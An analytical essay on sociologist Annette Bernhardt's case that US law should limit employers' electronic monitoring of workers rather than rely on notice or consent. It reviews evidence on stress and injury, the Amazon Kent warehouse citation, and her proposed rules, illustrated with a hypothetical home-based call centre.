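# Annette Bernhardt on limiting employers' electronic monitoring of workers

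## Who Bernhardt is and why she rejects consent as a safeguard

Annette Bernhardt is a sociologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies low-wage work in the United States and the technology employers use to watch and direct low-wage workers. She argues that American law should limit what employers may monitor, because neither telling workers about monitoring nor getting their consent protects them enough. She has made this argument mostly with co-authors at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, which produces research for unions, other worker organisations and policymakers.

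Her *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) records a doctorate from the University of Chicago in 1993 and many years of research on low-wage work. In the late 1990s she studied technology's effect on jobs in retail banking. She co-wrote *Divergent Paths* (2001), on economic mobility, and co-edited *Low-Wage America* (2003) and *The Gloves-Off Economy* (2008). From 2008 to 2013 she was policy co-director of the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, where she helped to survey how often employers in large American cities broke wage and labour law. She came to Berkeley in 2013, ran the Labor Center's Low-Wage Work Program from 2017 to 2020, and became director of its Technology and Work Program in 2021. The center later advertised for a new *Technology and Work Program Director* to start in spring 2026, and Bernhardt's title that year is Senior Tech Policy Advisor. She writes as an ally of organised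 labour and has sat on the boards and advisory councils of several labour groups, including one at the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation.

Bernhardt makes the argument in four texts, all co-written. She published the longest, *Data and Algorithms at Work*, in November 2021 with Lisa Kresge and Reem Suleiman, who were researchers in her program. It draws on interviews with workers and with technology and labour experts, on vendors' own material and on a large body of other people's research. In January 2022 the three sent the report to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was preparing a bill of rights for an automated society, with a covering letter, *General Comments by the UC Berkeley Labor Center on the OSTP Bill*. They then published a journal article, *The Data-Driven Workplace and the Case for Worker Technology Rights*, in the *ILR Review* in January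 2023. That June, when the White House office was asking for evidence on software that monitors and manages workers, Bernhardt, Kresge and Kung Feng sent it a second letter, *Response to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Request*. The passage on consent is by Bernhardt, Kresge and Suleiman, and appears in the 2021 report and again, nearly word for word, in the 2022 letter.

### What counts as electronic monitoring

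Employers hold a lot of information about workers that few people would call surveillance, such as credit reports, driving records and customer ratings. "Worker data" covers all of it, whether the employer recorded it, bought it or inferred it with software. Electronic monitoring is a narrower and more intrusive way of getting such data. Bernhardt and colleagues (2021) define it as "extensive, and often continuous, monitoring of worker behaviors and actions", and their examples include keystroke logs, screenshots, cameras, GPS in vehicles or phones, and sensors in wristbands. *Data and Algorithms in the Workplace* (2020), by their colleague Emlyn Bottomley, used a broader definition that included any observation of workers' activities or communications except direct observation by a person. A single camera over a loading dock would fit Bottomley's definition, but it would fit the 2021 definition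 only if it monitored people much of the time.

Algorithmic management means using software to schedule, direct, evaluate or discipline workers, often based on the results of monitoring. In a warehouse, for example, a handheld scanner monitors workers by logging the time between one item and the next. A program then manages them by turning those times into a productivity score, and it may send human resources a notice to fire someone whose score stays low. Employers can also use either practice without the other. A shop can draw up shifts from forecasts of customer demand without watching any individual, and a bus company can film its drivers all day and leave the footage to a human manager. Because a limit on monitoring would not affect the shop's scheduling software, Bernhardt and her co-authors wrote separate principles for data, monitoring and algorithms.

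### The law she was writing against

The closest thing to a federal rule on workplace monitoring is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which restricts intercepting other people's calls and messages. CalMatters, a California news outlet, explained in April 2022 that the Act's exemptions left employers free to spy on workers' written and spoken communications. One exemption lets a company that provides a communications system look at messages stored on it. Another allows listening in on business telephone equipment in the ordinary course of business. A third applies when one party to the communication has consented, and employers can get that consent by having new staff sign a policy with their other paperwork. The Act covers only communications, so it doesn't restrict silent video or tracking a delivery van's location.

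Connecticut and Delaware already required employers to tell workers about electronic monitoring when New York did the same in May 2022. CalMatters noted that none of the three states gave workers a right to review or correct the data. New York employers must also get a written acknowledgement from each new hire, but this does not limit what they may monitor. Illinois, Texas and Washington had laws on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans. According to Bottomley, these laws required advance notice and an explanation of how the data would be used.

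Bernhardt and colleagues called all this a "regulatory vacuum", which overstates it somewhat. They wrote that employers "aren't required to notify workers about electronic monitoring", but Connecticut and Delaware did require notice, and on the next page they mentioned states with a weak "notice and consent model". They also accepted that spying on union organising had long been illegal. They were still right in their main complaint, that federal law and most state law left employers to decide how much to monitor and for what purpose.

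In January 2023, after the report came out, California workers gained the full rights of the state's consumer privacy act, which applies to larger businesses. They can ask an employer what data it holds on them and ask it to correct or delete that data. Under the act, a business should also collect no more than its purpose reasonably requires, although the business has a large part in choosing that purpose. Bernhardt evidently thinks these rights are worth using, since the web page *Resources on tech and work for unions and other advocates* lists her as the person to email about a working group on workers' rights under the act. California has since passed laws aimed at the workplace. Lansing (2026) describes four of them as "beginner guardrails" in *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?*.

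### From unequal power to minimum standards

Most American workers have no union, and Bernhardt and colleagues argue that these workers have "little to no say over the policies and decisions that affect them" at work. The employer chooses the software, the metrics and the penalties. In nearly every state, it can also dismiss people at will, meaning for any reason the law does not specifically forbid, and the law seldom protects one worker's objection to a tracking app.

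A worker who objects to monitoring can refuse it and risk her job, or she can leave, which helps only if the next job is better. Bernhardt and her co-authors doubt that it will be. They write that low-wage workers, women and workers of colour face a labour market "often dominated by employers competing on the basis of cutting labor costs". A warehouse worker who moved to another warehouse with the same scanners and quotas would be no better off in this respect.

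They conclude that for these workers consent to new technology is not "meaningful". This makes most sense as a claim that a worker's agreement is poor evidence that the terms are fair, because a person who needs the wage would accept mild or harsh monitoring. Someone who taps "agree" on a timekeeping app has still agreed to something, and may well prefer the job with the app to no job at all. But a law that treats her agreement as permission will allow more or less whatever monitoring the employer writes into the terms.

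Notice has the same problem, since it is most useful to people who can act on it. A driver who learns that the cab camera records her lunch break still has to choose between the camera and the job. Even formal rights over data may go unused because workers lack the time or expertise to exercise them, or fear retaliation, as Bottomley observed.

Bernhardt supports disclosure but objects to laws that require only disclosure. She and her co-authors call it a prerequisite for effective regulation, and she told CalMatters that the systems are "literally a black box to both workers and policy makers", and to researchers too.

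The proposed remedy is similar to the minimum wage. American workers covered by the federal minimum cannot waive it, because a right that people could waive would do little for those with the least bargaining power. The minimum also helps employers who want to pay decently, because competitors cannot undercut them by paying less than that. Safety rules work in a similar way. Bernhardt and colleagues say that employment and labour laws "have long attempted to balance this asymmetry of power" through baseline standards and a mechanism for workers' voice. They propose the same for technology, with some monitoring banned even if the worker has agreed to it. They want legislation to set these limits and unions, where they exist, to bargain over technology. The proposals also include strong public enforcement and a right for workers to sue, which is unsurprising given that Bernhardt had spent years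 documenting employers who ignored existing standards.

### Why employment law and not only privacy law

Bernhardt and colleagues argue that extending consumer privacy law to workers would miss much of the problem, because consumer laws deal mainly with privacy and workers also have wages, health, working conditions and job security at stake. Suppose a warehouse tells its staff about the scanners, keeps the data secure and lets anyone correct an error. It has done most of what a privacy law built on notice and access would ask, but the quota it calculates from the data may still be fast enough to injure workers' backs. Workers can't lower that quota by correcting the data, because the data are already accurate. Setting a safe pace is a matter for safety law. Agencies that enforce employment law also already handle complaints about pay, injuries and discrimination, and Bernhardt and colleagues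 want them to supervise the new rules.

The choice creates a difficulty that they discuss only briefly. They want the protections to cover independent contractors, such as drivers for ride-hailing apps, as well as employees. Much of American employment law leaves contractors out, which gives companies an incentive to classify workers as contractors. A privacy statute can avoid this problem by protecting anyone whose data a business holds. To cover everyone, monitoring rules in employment law would need a broader definition of "worker" than many existing statutes use, and lawmakers would have to overcome opposition to that definition too.

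In *Evaluating Trends and Challenges in State Regulation of Workplace Technologies*, Khan and Bernhardt (2025) observed that American policymakers had rarely made effects on workers a central concern, and had more often focused on consumer privacy and existential risks from the most advanced AI models. They saw this starting to change, especially in 2025.

### What has to be true about labour markets

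Employers have ordinary reasons to supervise workers. They pay for working time, they are held responsible for accidents, and the law sometimes requires monitoring. The federal 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, for instance, requires states to electronically verify home care visits billed to Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Bernhardt and colleagues concede much of this. They write that using technology to monitor and manage productivity "is not harmful in and of itself", and they describe construction systems that warn workers about to walk into the path of heavy machinery. Business groups put more weight on such benefits. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce told CalMatters that new technologies had helped employees as well as employers to work more flexibly, and that the state should not stifle these technologies.

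Competition for workers is the more serious challenge. If people hate an employer's monitoring, that employer should have to pay them more or lose them to a rival, so the market would set some limit without any statute. In late 2021, just as the report appeared, Americans were quitting jobs at record rates, and restaurant workers were among the most likely to leave. This is hard to reconcile with a flat statement that low-wage workers cannot find better conditions elsewhere, since many were plainly looking and some found better pay.

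Employers can't compete for workers over monitoring as easily as over pay, though. A job advertisement can state the hourly wage, but an applicant will rarely learn from it how the employer counts pauses between tasks, and without that information she can't choose the employer with the better practice. A notice law could help if the notice reached applicants before they took the job. The case for going beyond notice therefore depends on whether even well-informed workers would find it too hard to leave, or would find much the same monitoring elsewhere.

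There is some evidence for the second possibility. Bernhardt and colleagues cite an autumn 2022 survey of 10,000 retail and food service workers at 140 employers, conducted by Kristen Harknett and Daniel Schneider of the Shift Project. Eighty per cent said their employer used technology to monitor the quality of their work. If that is roughly right, a shop worker looking for an unmonitored job in the same trade has few options. But the researchers recruited respondents through Facebook advertisements, and the figure does not separate light monitoring from oppressive monitoring, the difference that would lead a worker to change jobs. The letter acknowledges a "dearth of comprehensive, reliable data" on how many employers use these systems. The Census Bureau's 2018 and 2019 business surveys asked about technologies such as AI and robotics but not directly about monitoring.

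The 2021 report offers less evidence on how hard it is for workers to leave. When they dismiss consent, Bernhardt and colleagues cite writings on the unequal power that surveillance creates and on the limits of consent to digital technology in general. They do not estimate how easily low-wage workers change jobs, or how much pay those workers would give up to escape monitoring. The premise can hold even where a town has more than one employer, but it requires that the threat to quit be too weak to change what employers do, and this surely varies with the place, the trade and the state of the economy.

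Workers' ability to refuse monitoring also varies. "Women" is a very broad category to describe as unable to consent, and a senior engineer of either sex can refuse things that a warehouse picker cannot. Yet the authors want their standards to protect all workers, including the engineer. If she has several job offers, weak bargaining power cannot be the reason to forbid her employer from, for example, tracking her phone at the weekend. The reason has to be her privacy, or the likelihood that she would never find out about the tracking.

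## Monitoring at home, in warehouses and on the road

Even if workers cannot refuse monitoring, the case for limiting it depends partly on whether it harms them. Bernhardt and her co-authors tried to show this harm with examples from eleven industries, including hotels, hospitals and construction. Some of their evidence comes from vendors' own material, which is a good guide to what a product can do but not to how often employers use it that way. Three of their cases cover call-centre staff working at home, warehouse workers, and people who travel for their jobs, such as drivers and home care workers.

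### Call-centre staff at home

Call centres had monitored workers for decades before the pandemic, largely by recording calls. Bernhardt and colleagues describe a newer system at Teleperformance, a global company that handles customer calls for other businesses and runs work-at-home programmes. The system used webcams and computer vision software, which classifies what appears in images, to check whether workers at their computers were following company rules. If it detected a breach, such as using a mobile phone for something other than work, it could alert a manager, who could raise it with the worker immediately.

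Employers of remote staff can also log keystrokes and take screenshots, although the 2021 report lists these as general tools and doesn't link them to Teleperformance. Another vendor, Cogito, sells call centres software that analyses conversations as they happen. It prompts workers to express more empathy, for example, or to pace the call more efficiently, and gives supervisors a "customer experience score".

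The main harms alleged are stress and loss of privacy. A worker in a bank's fraud call centre told the researchers that constructive criticism was welcome, but that productivity monitoring caused anxiety about losing the job. Bernhardt and her co-authors write that "multiple studies" have documented how such intense monitoring affects stress. The study they cite for this, by Doellgast and O'Brady, concerned intensive monitoring of calls. It is not direct evidence about webcams, though being filmed at home all day may well be worse.

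### Remote work after 2020

Bernhardt and her co-authors thought the pandemic had sped up an existing trend. Employers who had sent their staff home made more use of webcams and tracking software. In workplaces that stayed open, some employers monitored social distancing, and vendors added "touchless" face recognition to time clocks. They warned that monitoring was especially likely to intrude on the private lives of people working at home, because the software captures so much. A webcam on a bedroom desk, for example, also films the room and perhaps other people who walk in.

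They wrote that it was "too early to assess" how much of this would become permanent. In 2022, PricewaterhouseCoopers surveyed human resources leaders and found that 37 per cent had already begun monitoring remote workers' productivity electronically, while another 35 per cent were considering or planning it. The consultancy Gartner found that the number of large businesses using monitoring tools had doubled since the start of the pandemic, to about 60 per cent of them.

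Hertel-Fernandez (2024) cites these figures in a review of earlier research in *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work*, a report for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research and grantmaking organisation. He cautions that some private-sector research of this kind lacks transparent methods, and designed a new survey to get better estimates. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,273 American workers in July 2024, using a sample intended to represent the whole workforce. Of these workers, 83 per cent regularly used a phone, tablet or computer for work, and 52 per cent of those users said their employer monitored that use some or all of the time.

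Monitoring of work devices was therefore common four years after the first lockdowns. A single survey that combines home and on-site workers cannot show how much of this monitoring began in 2020, or whether the employers who adopted webcams kept them.

### Warehouse workers

A warehouse scanner times each item and records the worker's errors. Managers may count a long gap between scans as time "off task" and penalise the worker for it, although she may have met a blocked aisle or gone to the toilet. Employers can program the system to message workers who fall behind, and some display productivity scores on "leaderboards" like those in video games. As a last step, the system can send an automated dismissal notice to human resources.

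Other equipment sets the pace directly. Some workers wear headsets through which software tells them where to go and what to pick up, and they confirm each task aloud. Others follow a robotic cart from one shelf to the next. A former warehouse worker told the researchers that managers posted a chart after every break showing how many items each person was scanning, which made the worker anxious and hurried.

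Bernhardt and her co-authors allege that this kind of management pushes people to work fast enough to injure themselves. They also argue that strict quotas discourage workers from taking the paid breaks they are legally entitled to, which amounts to lost wages. In both cases the harm comes mostly from the quota and the penalty for missing it. An employer could set a gentler pace and still use the scanners to track its stock. But without constant measurement, a strict quota for each worker would be hard to enforce across a large warehouse.

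### Drivers and home care workers

Sensors in a delivery van or lorry can record its location, speed, braking, acceleration and lane changes, and whether the driver is wearing a seatbelt. Cameras and microphones record what happens in the cab. Some employers add software that analyses the driver's face for signs of fatigue or of distractions such as eating or texting. Fleet managers turn these data into scores, and can use the recordings to challenge a driver's account of conditions on the road.

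Much of this monitoring could prevent crashes. But one delivery driver described an app that lowered the driver's score for sudden stops and fast driving, and repeated bad scores led to a written warning. The driver slowed down and fell behind on deliveries. The app probably made the driving safer, but the employer apparently hadn't adjusted the workload to match.

Phone apps raise a different problem because workers carry their phones home. Construction firms use apps that clock workers in when they cross a virtual boundary around the site and can store where they travelled during the day. Some cleaning companies use GPS to check that janitors are on site. Bernhardt and colleagues warn that some apps can track a phone's location even when its owner isn't working. An employer could infer a worker's religion or sexuality from where she spends her weekend. They show that the technology allows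 this, but don't estimate how many employers leave the tracking on after work.

Home care workers are unusual in that the government requires some of their monitoring. To prevent fraud, the federal rule on Medicaid visits mentioned earlier requires a record of who provided care, who received it, what the service was, and when and where it took place. When the report appeared, California asked workers only to enter these details in an online portal. Other states issued handheld devices, and some made workers install an app that tracked their location in real time. States could also require a face scan or fingerprint to confirm the identity of the worker or the client.

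This is one of the report's best examples because it compares mild and intrusive ways of doing the same job. It would be stronger with figures on fraud. A portal relies on workers to report truthfully, so a state could argue that location tracking catches false claims that the portal misses. California's choice shows that a state could meet the federal requirement without tracking anyone's phone, but not whether the two methods work equally well.

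### How common monitoring is

Bernhardt has acknowledged that no one has measured these practices well. In the 2023 letter, Bernhardt and colleagues could offer only indirect evidence from federal data, such as a finding that firms using specialised software employed 64 per cent of American workers. Many such programs allow monitoring, but not every employer necessarily uses them for it. In the letter, they also cited the labour organisation Coworker.org's count of 550 products for monitoring and managing workers, which is also indirect evidence because it counts products on sale.

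A year later, Hertel-Fernandez's survey filled part of this gap by asking workers directly. About 68 per cent reported at least one kind of electronic monitoring some or all of the time. Cameras, reported by 45 per cent, were the second most common kind after monitoring of work devices, while 37 per cent reported productivity monitoring and 27 per cent location monitoring. In organisations with at least 1,000 workers, 88 per cent reported some form of monitoring, compared with 43 per cent in those with fewer than ten.

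In 2024, workers reported similar levels of monitoring whatever their pay or education, although the 2021 report had predicted that invasive monitoring would be more likely in low-wage jobs. The total may hide differences in severity, because it counts an accountant with a monitored laptop in the same way as a packer with a quota. Rates did differ by race, with 82 per cent of Black workers, 73 per cent of Hispanic workers and 65 per cent of white workers reporting monitoring. Hertel-Fernandez attributes these differences to the workers' occupations and industries.

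Workers' answers can be wrong, since some people may not know about monitoring that their employer conceals and others may suspect monitoring that doesn't exist. This matters most for tracking outside working hours. In the Shift Project's 2022 survey of retail and food service workers, nearly a quarter thought it at least somewhat likely that their employer monitored them outside work. The researchers presented this as an initial finding at a California Labor Lab conference in May 2023. It shows that the worry is widespread, but is weak evidence of how much off-duty tracking takes place.

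Employers' resistance to unions is one area with some evidence of change over time. Hertel-Fernandez cites surveys of union organisers which found that employers used electronic surveillance in 14 per cent of union elections between 1999 and 2003 and in 32 per cent between 2016 and 2021. But Bernhardt and her co-authors acknowledged in 2023 that most evidence in this area concerned what the systems could do rather than their effect on workers' ability to organise.

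### Stress, speed and injury

The broadest evidence on stress comes from a 2022 meta-analysis in which Daniel Ravid and four co-authors pooled the results of 94 studies of electronic performance monitoring. As Bernhardt and colleagues summarise it, monitoring increased workers' stress whatever the characteristics of the system, on measures ranging from psychological strain to physical symptoms. Ravid and his co-authors also found "little evidence" that monitoring improved performance.

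This is a better basis for the claim about stress than any single survey. But the summary in the letter doesn't give the size of the effect or the number of studies that were experiments. The size matters because a law would be easier to justify if monitoring caused severe stress than if it made people slightly more tense. Experiments matter because a survey comparing monitored with unmonitored workers can't rule out that employers monitor jobs that were already stressful.

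The result on performance helps Bernhardt's case, because employers lose less from legal limits on monitoring if it does little for performance. But the result also makes it harder to explain how monitoring drives warehouse workers to an unsafe pace. The two claims can both be true, but anyone who relies on them needs to explain how. Performance includes quality as well as speed, and monitoring tied to a quota and the threat of dismissal may have effects that milder monitoring lacks. An average over 94 studies would not necessarily reveal those effects.

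Hertel-Fernandez's data relate more directly to speed. The table compares workers who said their employer monitored their productivity electronically all the time with those who said it never did, before any adjustment for differences between their jobs.

| Reported by the worker | Monitored all the time | Never monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Works faster than is healthy or safe, all or some of the time | 46% | 15% |
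| Feels anxious at work, all or some of the time | 53% | 41% |
| Injured at work in the past year | about 9% | about 4% |
| Injury needing medical attention | 7% | 2% |
| Injury needing time off | 5% | under 1% |

The gap in speed is very large, much larger than the gap in anxiety. Warehouses are more dangerous and more closely monitored than most offices, so injury rates would probably differ even if monitoring had no effect. Hertel-Fernandez therefore adjusted the figures for characteristics of the workers and their workplaces, and constantly monitored workers were still nearly twice as likely to report an injury, at 9.6 per cent against 5.2 per cent.

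That makes an innocent explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Two warehouses of the same size in the same industry can handle very different goods, and the one with heavier boxes might have both more injuries and more monitoring. Workers who have been hurt may also notice the monitoring more. Only about 7 per cent of the sample, roughly 90 people, reported any injury, so the comparison of injury rates rests on small numbers. Hertel-Fernandez calls the evidence suggestive and says the survey cannot definitively establish cause.

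Other research has similar findings and similar limits. A survey of American and Canadian call-centre workers in 2022 and 2023 found lower well-being and job satisfaction where employers used automated management more intensively. A survey of nearly 1,500 Amazon warehouse workers at more than 400 sites found high rates of injury, and many workers felt they had to work too fast. The workers also reported more monitoring at Amazon than in their other jobs.

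### Amazon's warehouse in Kent

Washington State tried to establish the link between monitoring and injury in a legal case. In March 2022 its safety regulator, the Department of Labor and Industries, cited Amazon for conditions at a warehouse in Kent, near Seattle, and fined the company $60,000. Inspectors evaluated 12 work processes and found that 10 created a serious risk of injury to the back, shoulders, wrists or knees, according to the department's announcement, *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center* (2022). The department classed the violation as wilful because it had already cited Amazon for similar problems elsewhere in the state.

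Most of the citation concerned lifting, bending and repetitive movement, but in one item the Washington State Department of Labor and Industries (2022) alleged "a direct connection" between Amazon's systems for monitoring and disciplining employees and musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, joints and similar tissues). It reasoned that Amazon pressed workers to keep up a very high pace without enough time to recover. The department had used the same wording in May 2021, when it cited an Amazon warehouse in DuPont.

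The regulator's suggested remedies included adjustable platforms, vacuum lifts, job rotation, planned rest and a pace of work based on an analysis of injury risk. None of them required Amazon to stop monitoring workers. The regulator evidently thought that Amazon could make the work safe by changing the equipment and the pace, even if it kept the scanners.

Amazon appealed and has won so far. After months of testimony, Judge Stephen Pfeifer of the state's Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals dismissed the Kent citation and three others in July 2024. Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024) reported that Pfeifer found Amazon's safety programme robust and the department "unpersuasive" in linking high injury rates to specific jobs. Before the ruling was public, Insurance Journal (2024) carried Amazon's account that the judge had also found too little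 evidence that the pace was hazardous. The board refused to review the decision that October. The department then said it would appeal to the superior court, which could decide the case again on the same trial record.

The citation therefore doesn't prove that Amazon's monitoring injured people, although it often looks like proof when quoted alone. Judge Pfeifer had to decide whether the department had shown a recognised hazard in particular jobs at three warehouses, so the dismissal doesn't prove that the monitoring was harmless either. According to the Bend Bulletin, the department told the board that injuries were far more common at Amazon than in any other case it had brought. The parties disagreed about what caused those injuries.

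The history of the case gives Bernhardt a practical argument for more specific rules. Inspectors opened the DuPont inspection in November 2020, and more than three and a half years later the state had failed to prove the hazard under a general duty to keep workplaces safe. Washington now also has a law specifically on warehouse quotas. The Washington State Department of Labor and Industries announced the first citations under it in April 2025. Its *Warehouse quota violations result in fines for Auburn distribution center* (2025) reported that a Safeway warehouse often tracked toilet visits, breaks and movements to the minute to enforce its quotas. The department fined Safeway more than $26,000. A sceptic could fairly reply that legislators should be slow to write specific rules against a danger that the state failed to prove in the Amazon case.

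### Monitoring that protects workers

The 2024 survey gives some support to Bernhardt's concession that productivity monitoring is not harmful in itself. Among monitored workers, Hertel-Fernandez found no relationship between reports of injury or working too fast and the use of monitoring for safety or to help people improve. But 57 per cent of those who strongly agreed that their employer used monitoring for discipline said they worked too fast, compared with 14 per cent of those who strongly disagreed.

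These answers record what workers believed about their employer's motives. Someone under heavy pressure may be quicker to see monitoring as punishment, whatever the employer intended. The answers may also conflict with the meta-analysis, which found more stress regardless of the type of system. But the two studies measured different things, so both could be right. For example, a safety camera might cause some stress without making anybody hurry.

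Employers can also change what monitoring equipment is used for after they install it. A school bus driver told Bernhardt's team that the cameras on the buses were originally there to protect the children, but that three of them now pointed at the driver and recorded constantly. The driver said managers used the footage in personnel matters and read drivers' text messages through the cameras during breaks, when no children were on board.

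How closely a hotel panic button monitors housekeepers depends on its design. Housekeepers carry the buttons to call for help if a guest assaults or harasses them, and unions have supported laws requiring hotels to provide them. Some buttons transmit a housekeeper's location only when she presses them, while others track her throughout her shift. The hotel can use that record to judge how fast she cleans.

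## The limits proposed in the 2021 report

The rules that Bernhardt and colleagues proposed in 2021 would normally require a hotel choosing between those two kinds of panic button to buy the one that transmits only when a housekeeper presses it, because it does the same job with less tracking. They wrote the rules as principles for legislators rather than as a draft statute, and left some of the most important terms undefined. They drew on American and European proposals and on the advice of a working group in California. The rules would protect employees, contractors, job applicants and people who work from home, and would bind employers, their subcontractors and their software vendors.

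### What an employer would have to disclose

An employer would have to tell workers, in terms they can understand, which technologies it uses, what data these collect and what rights workers have. If it monitors workers, it would have to give a more detailed notice explaining which activities it monitors, how, when and where it does so, and what data it gathers. The notice would also have to cover what the monitoring is for, why it is necessary and how the results could affect decisions about workers' jobs.

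Under the 2021 proposal, an employer would have to commit in writing to a purpose for its monitoring and file the notice with the agencies that enforce wage, safety and discrimination law. If a school district had said that its bus cameras were there to protect children, an inspector could compare that statement with how managers used the footage against drivers. The notice laws in Connecticut, Delaware and New York require much less. Route Fifty's *States tackle transparency in early responses to workplace surveillance tech* (2026) describes them as covering phone, email and internet use.

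### The permitted purposes

An employer could monitor workers electronically only if this was "strictly necessary to enable core business tasks", to protect workers' safety or to meet a legal duty. Even then, the employer would have to monitor as few workers as possible, collect as little data as possible and use the least invasive method that worked. To keep a reversing digger from hitting people, for example, a builder could put sensors on the digger and on workers near it, but could not film the whole site.

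Preventing theft is not on the list of purposes, and the safety purpose is limited to workers. Some hospitals use electronic badges to check whether staff wash their hands, which mainly protects patients. A hospital would have to argue that infection control is a core business task or a legal duty. It would probably succeed, but "core business tasks" would then have to be read broadly.

Bernhardt and her co-authors also propose a stricter rule for worker data in general. Employers should collect data only when it is "necessary and essential for workers to do their jobs". Read literally, this rule conflicts with their proposals on discrimination, which would make employers test their software for unequal effects by race and gender. An employer may need to know workers' race to run that test, but workers don't need to provide that information to do their jobs. Legislators would have to widen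 the data rule or add exceptions.

### Why productivity tracking gets a review

Productivity is not a listed purpose either, but Bernhardt and her co-authors don't propose a ban on tracking it. They want productivity monitoring to face "higher scrutiny", with health and safety agencies checking that employers don't use it to speed up work to dangerous levels. They don't explain why they preferred a review to a ban, but the choice fits their view that the danger comes from how hard an employer pushes people. A warehouse can use the same count of parcels to decide how many staff it needs or to set a quota that hurts people. A ban would stop both uses, whereas a safety agency could order a slower pace and still allow the count, much as Washington's regulator tried to do at Amazon's warehouse in Kent.

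The agencies are not ready to review quotas. Bernhardt and her co-authors write in the report that American safety law lacks sufficient standards for the stress, repetitive movement and fatigue that productivity systems can cause. They would let agencies write new rules, but until an agency did so, its reviewers would have few standards for judging a quota. They don't specify whether an employer must wait for approval before it starts counting workers' output. Approving every quota in advance would be an enormous task, but if agencies reviewed quotas only after complaints, some workers would get hurt first.

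Daniel Ravid, who led the 2022 meta-analysis, also told Scientific American that monitoring by itself does little for productivity. If he is right, an employer could rarely show that monitoring was "strictly necessary" for getting more work done. It would have a stronger case for needing the monitoring data to calculate pay or plan shifts.

### What no purpose would excuse

Some monitoring would be unlawful whatever the employer's reason. Employers could not monitor break rooms, restrooms and similar places. They also could not monitor off-duty workers, and would have to disable GPS and other trackers when a worker is off the job. They could not sell or license worker data to anyone. They could not use technology to find, watch or punish people who organise a union, or to screen out job applicants who seem likely to support one.

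The off-duty ban is the easiest of these to apply because it doesn't require weighing the employer's interests against the worker's. Some people who oppose much of the rest also support it. Eli Clemens of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants employers to adopt more workplace technology, gives off-duty tracking as an example of monitoring that goes too far. But Clemens (2025), in *How Data-Rich Workplaces Can Improve Worker Safety, Health, and Experience*, argues that lawmakers should regulate how employers use a technology rather than ban whole categories of it.

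Bernhardt and her co-authors would prohibit facial recognition in monitoring, because researchers have found high error rates and racial bias. They would also prohibit "unproven, questionable, or particularly invasive technologies" in general. Their rules on algorithms would stop employers from analysing facial expressions or using software to judge a worker's emotions, personality or health. The argument about errors and bias would weaken if facial recognition became accurate for everyone, although the objection that it is invasive would remain. The ban on "unproven" technologies is harder to apply, since every new product is unproven at first and the principles don't set a standard of proof.

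### Discipline, assessment and enforcement

Even if the monitoring were lawful, an employer could not rely "exclusively or even mainly" on the data to decide on hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. A person would have to make an independent assessment from other sources. Workers would get full documentation of any decision that the data had informed, and could challenge the decision.

Bernhardt and her co-authors reason that even good monitoring captures only part of an event. Clemens gives the example of a lorry driver whose safety score drops after braking hard to avoid a deer, and he too thinks workers should be able to contest such flags. The rule may not burden employers much. The HR Policy Association, an employers' group, surveyed its members in June 2023 and reported that most respondents did not use monitoring data to inform any employment decisions. But the association ran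 the survey to prepare comments for the White House, and its members had an obvious interest in giving that answer.

The rule works better for scores than for recordings. If a call recording captures a worker shouting abuse at a customer, it is probably better evidence than anything else the manager could find, yet the rule would bar the manager from relying mainly on it. Legislators could treat a recording of a specific event differently from a score, but the 2021 principles do not make that distinction.

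Employers would also have to carry out an impact assessment before introducing a system and keep evaluating the system while they used it. The assessment would cover discrimination, physical and mental health, privacy and economic harm. Workers and their unions would take part at every stage and could dispute the result. The employer would send the assessment to the relevant agencies, which could halt a harmful system. The employer would also be legally liable for any harm the system caused.

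Such assessments can become a formality. A New York City law requires employers to have hiring software audited for bias, but Alexandra Mateescu of the research institute Data & Society notes in *Challenging Worker Datafication* that civil rights groups criticised the final law for major loopholes and for omitting age and disability. Bernhardt's version is tougher because an agency could stop the system, but the employer would still prepare the initial evidence.

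Agencies would investigate complaints, impose penalties and audit employers on their own initiative. Workers could also sue employers directly, which would give them some recourse if an agency lacked the staff or the will to act. Employers could not retaliate against workers who sued.

### An invented call centre

A hypothetical company that answers calls for a bank illustrates how the rules would work together. Its 300 employees all work from home. The company wants to film them by webcam throughout their shifts, log their keystrokes, take a screenshot every ten minutes and track their location through an app on their phones. It describes all this in a clear notice, and every worker signs. If the law required only notice, the company could then begin all of this monitoring.

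The location app is the easiest part to reject. The company wants to check that staff are working from their registered address. If the app keeps reporting their location after work, it breaks the ban on off-duty tracking. Even if it runs only during shifts, the company would have to explain why a less invasive check, such as looking at where the work computer connects to the internet, would not be enough.

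The keystroke logs would record everything people typed, including passwords and private messages. That is far more than the company needs to measure output, because the phone system already shows how many calls each person takes and how long they last. The company could still record who opened which customer's account, which would help it investigate fraud. Screenshots of everyone's whole screen, six times an hour, would also collect far more than the company needs.

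The webcams are a harder case. The ban on facial recognition rules out the company's plan to use software that matches each worker's face to a stored photograph. But the company also wants to stop staff from photographing customers' card details, which is a reasonable concern. If it could hide card numbers from the screen, or have customers enter them on their own keypads, the filming would fail the least-invasive test. If neither method worked, the company could argue that the cameras were strictly necessary to handle payments, and the 2021 rules would not clearly forbid them.

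Bernhardt and her co-authors warn that monitoring people at home is especially intrusive, but they propose no specific rule about homes. Their list of protected places consists of the break room and "sensitive areas like the restroom". A worker whose desk is in her bedroom could argue that a bedroom is a sensitive area, but the company would reply that it is also her workplace for eight hours a day. The California Labor Lab, a research centre with federal funding, proposes nearly the same permitted purposes, but its paper *The Impacts of Electronic Monitoring on Worker Mental Health* recommends limiting employers' ability to monitor personal spaces such as workers' homes and vehicles.

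The company's call counts would probably still be allowed, subject to review by a safety agency, but that depends on what "core business tasks" means. On a narrow reading, the company may monitor only what it needs to get a call answered, such as who is logged in and free to talk. If supervising staff also counts as a core task, almost any monitoring could qualify, provided no milder method worked as well. The words "strictly necessary" favour the narrow reading. But there would be little productivity monitoring left to review if the narrow reading excluded nearly all of it, so Bernhardt and her co-authors must have meant something broader.

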